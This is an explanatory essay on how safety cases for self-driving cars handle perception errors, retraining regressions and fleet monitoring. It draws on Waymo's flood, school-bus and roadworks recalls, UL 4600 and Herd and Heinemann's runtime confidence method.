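The two patterns bring back both types of error in another form. Obeying a dangerous instruction is like a miss, and refusing a safe one is like a false alarm. Engineers could count both, but the correct response depends on the scene. "Turn left now" is safe on an empty road and dangerous when a car is approaching, so a model that fails to detect the car may obey when it should refuse.

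Without an object list, engineers have no boxes to compare with the labels, so they cannot calculate the usual precision and recall. They can instead count errors in behaviour by running the same simulated scene with and without a pedestrian in the car's path. If the car drives into her path as if the road were empty, it has in effect missed her. If it brakes hard when she is absent and nothing else is in the way, that is in effect a false alarm. The model's written explanation is weaker evidence, because the model may mention a pedestrian and still not slow down for her.

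Counting how often a car behaves dangerously is closer to what matters for safety than counting its perception errors, but it reveals less about the cause. A car that fails to yield to a pedestrian may not have detected her, or may have detected her and wrongly predicted that she would wait. If engineers count only crashes, they need more data. Suppose a dangerous perception error occurs in one of every 10,000 approaches to a pedestrian and causes a crash one time in ten. Crashes then occur in one of every 100,000 approaches, so measuring their rate with the same relative precision takes about ten times as many approaches. Retraining can change both perception and driving, so the old evidence about either may no longer apply.

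### Can a safety case become paperwork?

One objection to safety cases is that they reward good documentation more than safe vehicles. Phil Koopman, who helped write UL 4600, said in *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* (Mobility Engineering), "We're not standardizing the product". The standard requires an independent assessor, but *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* describes the assessor's main task as checking that the case is complete and traceable. A case could pass that check by citing a document for every claim, even if many of those documents contain weak evidence.

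For each of the smallest claims in a safety argument, the RAISE algorithm searches the system's documents for suitable support, but it has no step for finding evidence that contradicts the claim. Burton found that published work on safety cases had not yet defined detailed criteria for the evidence that safety cases need.

Defenders of written safety arguments can reply that writing an argument down makes its gaps easier to find. Salay and colleagues could spot the missing link between a crash limit and a detection rate because an earlier template stated both. Bloomfield and colleagues stress that a safety case is far more than its diagram, and held two workshops in which outside experts looked for defeaters in their templates.

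This reply is convincing only if the reviewers understand the technology and have the power to reject the case. They can ask the team which test result would have made it withdraw the main claim. If the team cannot name one, the tests probably had little influence on the conclusion. Paterson and colleagues cite several projects that applied AMLAS, which is evidence that engineers can use the method but not that it prevents accidents.

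## Keeping the argument valid after release

A safety case describes one version of a car in the conditions its developers expected. After release, the operator sends the car to new cities, people start riding new kinds of scooter, lenses get scratched, and engineers retrain the network. Each change invalidates a different part of the evidence.

| Change | Evidence that no longer applies | Evidence that still applies |
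|---|---|---|
| New city | Operational profile, average error rates, estimates of undiscovered conditions | Error rates for conditions that both cities share |
| New kind of object | The claim that the data cover what the car will meet | Results for the older kinds of object |
| Worn or misaligned sensor | Tests with clean, aligned sensors, and correlations between channels | Hazard analysis and error limits |
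| Retrained network | Miss rates, false-alarm rates, thresholds and proofs | Hazard analysis, error limits and unused test images |
| New tracking, prediction or planning software | Error limits and simulated crash rates | Detector results on recorded images |

The last row is easy to overlook because the detector hasn't changed. In the stopped-car example, it took 14 missed frames in a row to cause a crash because the tracker kept the car in the world model for nine of them. If engineers shortened that to four frames to remove ghosts sooner, nine missed frames in a row would be enough to cause a crash.

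### Detections lost in retraining

A retrained network can make fewer errors overall and still miss people whom the old one found. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) calls this a negative flip and defines its rate as

$$\text{NFR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left(\hat{y}_i^{\text{new}} \ne y_i,\ \hat{y}_i^{\text{old}} = y_i\right),$$

the share of $N$ test examples that the old network got right and the new one gets wrong. A positive flip is the reverse. The overall error rate changes by the difference between the two, so a better average shows only that the gains outnumber the losses.

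Gottschalk and colleagues' letter-recognition networks had an accuracy of about 91% and an error correlation of 0.71. At those values, if one network replaced another, about 2.4% of all letters would change from correct to incorrect, and as many would change from incorrect to correct. If the new network were one percentage point more accurate, with the same correlation, about 1.8% would still change from correct to incorrect.

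Pedestrian detectors vary in a similar way. *Revisiting the Evaluation* found that, for at least one design, changing only the random starting values produced some detectors that could find every nearby pedestrian and others that missed at least one at every threshold.

*Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) places most negative flips near decision boundaries. If a half-hidden pedestrian scores 0.52 against a threshold of 0.50, an update can easily push the score below the threshold. Adding a class can do this too. With raw scores of 3 for pedestrian, 2 for road sign and 0 for car, the softmax probability for pedestrian is 71%. If developers add a class for scooter riders and the image also scores 3 for that class, the probability for pedestrian drops to 41%. Retraining on a larger dataset can also cause negative flips, and *Targeting Negative Flips in Active Learning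 using Validation Sets* (2024) measures their rate.

A team can run the old and new versions on the same recordings and inspect every encounter where they disagree. This is an easy way to find detections that the new version has lost, but it doesn't reveal people whom both versions miss. It also doesn't show that the new version meets a very low error limit. Showing that requires a new test as large as the first.

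### A flooded road in San Antonio

On 20 April 2026, an unoccupied Waymo car drove into floodwater in San Antonio, Texas. The water swept it into a creek, according to AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026). Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles and stated in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the car had detected "potentially untraversable flood water" on a road with a 40 mph limit and continued at reduced speed.

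So the perception software detected the water, and the stated defect is the driving decision to slow down instead of stopping. But Waymo left the field for the cause blank. It did not say how far away the car detected the water, how certain the detection was, or how deep the software judged the water to be. A car that mistakes a metre of water for ten centimetres has made a perception error even though it detected the water. Glen Chou of Georgia Tech told WSB-TV, in *Waymo pauses service in another state after Atlanta flooding issue* (2026), that autonomous cars typically struggle to estimate the depth of puddles.

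Waymo's first remedy was to narrow the operational design domain. On the day of the incident, it began using weather controls and map changes to keep its cars from operating when and where flooding was more likely on faster roads. The regulator's letter of 11 May, NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), lists the final remedy as still under development.

The interim remedy makes the safety argument depend on knowing where floods will occur. CBS News reported in *Waymo expands service pause affecting Atlanta to 4 Texas cities* that another unoccupied car stopped in deep water in Atlanta on 20 May, before the National Weather Service had issued any warning. A passenger in a different car told WSB-TV that the car slowed less than she expected before it hit the water. The cause could be a perception error or a bad decision. Waymo paused service in Atlanta,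 Nashville and four Texas cities.

Stopping for water causes problems too. On 18 November, Waymo paused service in San Francisco after several cars could not get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams, according to *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026). Five days later, it paused service across the Bay Area ahead of forecast storms, as ABC News reported in *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area ahead of stormy Thanksgiving* (2026).

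### School buses, before and after the fix

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traces its school-bus recall to a software release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how its cars predict what other road users intend to do. The cars already had a feature for getting out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. After the update, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out.

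Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. It updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall on 10 December.

The filing attributes the fault to prediction and to the priority the cars gave to moving. The cars had stopped or were stopping, so they had presumably detected a reason to stop. Waymo did not state whether they tracked the lights and the stop arm continuously. If the stop arm had disappeared from a car's world model for a few seconds, the car might have behaved similarly.

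One incident after the fix had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a Waymo car that stopped for a bus in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. The car sent a query to a remote worker in Michigan to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The missed signal was therefore a human error, which a change to the car's priorities could not prevent. The preliminary account does not explain why the worker gave that answer, or whether the car sent the query because its perception was uncertain or because it always sends one.

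In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 vehicles to find out whether the fix was adequate. Most of the reported incidents had happened after the fix, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March.

Waymo's software fix could have reduced school bus incidents even though most of those NHTSA counted came after it. The fault was in wide use for about two months before the fix, and almost a year passed between the fix and the query. Ignoring school holidays and changes in fleet size, slightly more than half of the total would come after the fix even if it prevented 80% of incidents. If the incidents ended in March, however, the fix cannot have prevented much more than half of them. Outsiders can't calculate the rate because NHTSA marked the total as confidential,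 as Bot Mutiny notes in *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

Waymo was more explicit about perception in a recall over motorway roadworks, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In six events in Phoenix, its cars did not recognise signs that closed a ramp. The company attributed seven later events near San Francisco to wrong priorities "and/or" a failure to recognise the construction zone, so even in this recall the share due to perception is unknown.

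### What a fleet can notice by itself

Waymo found the first known school-bus event through field monitoring. UL 4600 links such monitoring to the safety case through safety performance indicators. Each indicator is a measured quantity with a limit, and developers attach it to a particular claim. If the quantity exceeds the limit, the claim is false. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd and Heinemann, 2026) distinguishes lagging indicators, such as the number of accidents, from leading ones, such as the number of low-confidence classifications.

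A fleet can detect many false alarms without human help. If a car brakes for a pedestrian and its sensors then show bare road where the pedestrian was detected, the software can record a false positive. It can also count alarms from its run-time monitors and identify late detections, such as when a person first enters the world model 10 metres ahead on an open road.

Misses without consequences go unrecorded. If the detector misses a pedestrian who stays on the pavement, nothing triggers the car to save the recording. Suppose one miss in 1,000 leads to hard braking or a collision. Five such events in a month would then imply about 5,000 misses. If there are three the next month, the drop could be chance, so nobody can tell whether the detector has improved.

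Later sensor data can reveal some of these misses. After the drive, software can work backwards from the detection, as labellers do by hand, and count the earlier frames in which the world model omitted the pedestrian. It can also use a larger network that is too slow to run in the car. This works only if the car kept the earlier frames, and it will not find anyone whom every sensor and network missed throughout.

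### Updating confidence during operation

Herd and Heinemann propose a method for turning such indicators into a running measure of confidence in a claim. They demonstrate it in simulation with a network that detects traffic cones at roadworks. Before release, the network found 2,334 cones and missed 106. As in CUBICS, $r$ successes and $s$ failures leave an uncertainty of $2/(r+s+2)$. The method splits the rest into belief and disbelief:

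$$b = \frac{r}{r+s+2}, \qquad d = \frac{s}{r+s+2}.$$

For the cone detector, belief is 0.956, disbelief 0.043 and uncertainty 0.001. Herd and Heinemann then increase the uncertainty to allow for doubts about the dataset.

In operation, a monitor examines ten frames at a time. A frame fails if the network misses at least half of the cones within a set distance. The method adds the new successes and failures to the old evidence, then moves some belief to disbelief in proportion to the disbelief calculated from those ten frames alone. Belief therefore rises slowly while frames pass and drops immediately after a failure.

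Suppose two of the ten frames fail, leaving aside the extra uncertainty. Adding the counts would lower belief only from 0.956 to 0.955. Disbelief for the ten frames is 2/12, or 17%. If the penalty moves that share of the belief, belief drops to about 0.80. It would then take about 7,600 frames without a failure, or about four minutes at 30 frames a second, to bring belief back to 0.95.

This makes the method more useful as an alarm than as an estimate of the miss rate. Herd and Heinemann deliberately chose a fast response over an exact statistical update. A more serious problem is that a frame with no cones counts as a success. Four minutes on a road without cones could restore confidence in a network that had just missed half the cones at a building site. Counting only frames that contain cones would fix this.

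The method also assumes that successive groups of frames are independent, although each group lasts only a third of a second. It can count misses only because the simulator provides the position of every cone. On a real road, the monitor would need a substitute, such as disagreements with lidar or misses reconstructed after the drive.

### Crash statistics instead of error rates

Once a fleet has driven far enough, its crash record may seem to make component error rates unnecessary. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had covered over 270 million miles without a driver. Waymo calculates that they were in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been, an 82% reduction, which implies about 185 crashes instead of about 1,026. It also calculates a 95% reduction in crashes with serious injuries or worse. For the period to March, Quartz (2026) reports a 93% reduction in crashes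 that injured pedestrians.

Crashes matter more to pedestrians than missed frames do, but deriving a crash rate from a miss rate requires assumptions about exposure, planning and independence. In the stopped-car example, the independence assumption alone changed the result by a factor of about 700. Crash records need no such assumptions. They include every interaction between the detector, tracker and planner, and every unforeseen triggering condition, as often as each occurs. If a calculation from component error rates predicted far more crashes than the fleet had, the calculation would be wrong.

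This is a strong argument about the cars that drove those miles, but a weaker one for releasing the next version. The fleet drove about 50 million miles between March and June, or nearly 4 million a week, so it has two or three injury crashes a week. If an update doubled that rate, there would be about 11 injury crashes in two weeks instead of five or six. Engineers might well notice the increase, but only after those five or six extra crashes.

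The 270 million miles also combine many software releases and come from only five metropolitan areas. Waymo compares its cars with human drivers on surface streets, so the comparison is little help in judging how they handle roadworks on a motorway. The company calls the data "retrospective validation" and uses other methods to decide whether its software is ready.

In Zhao and colleagues' example, a car must drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it is no deadlier than human drivers. Waymo's total would fall just short of that even if the same software had driven every mile and nobody had died.

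Some dangerous faults don't affect the injury figures. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, according to NHTSA, when their software had a fault that could make them pass a stopped school bus. They drove roughly 18 million miles in two months with this fault, and it caused no collisions.
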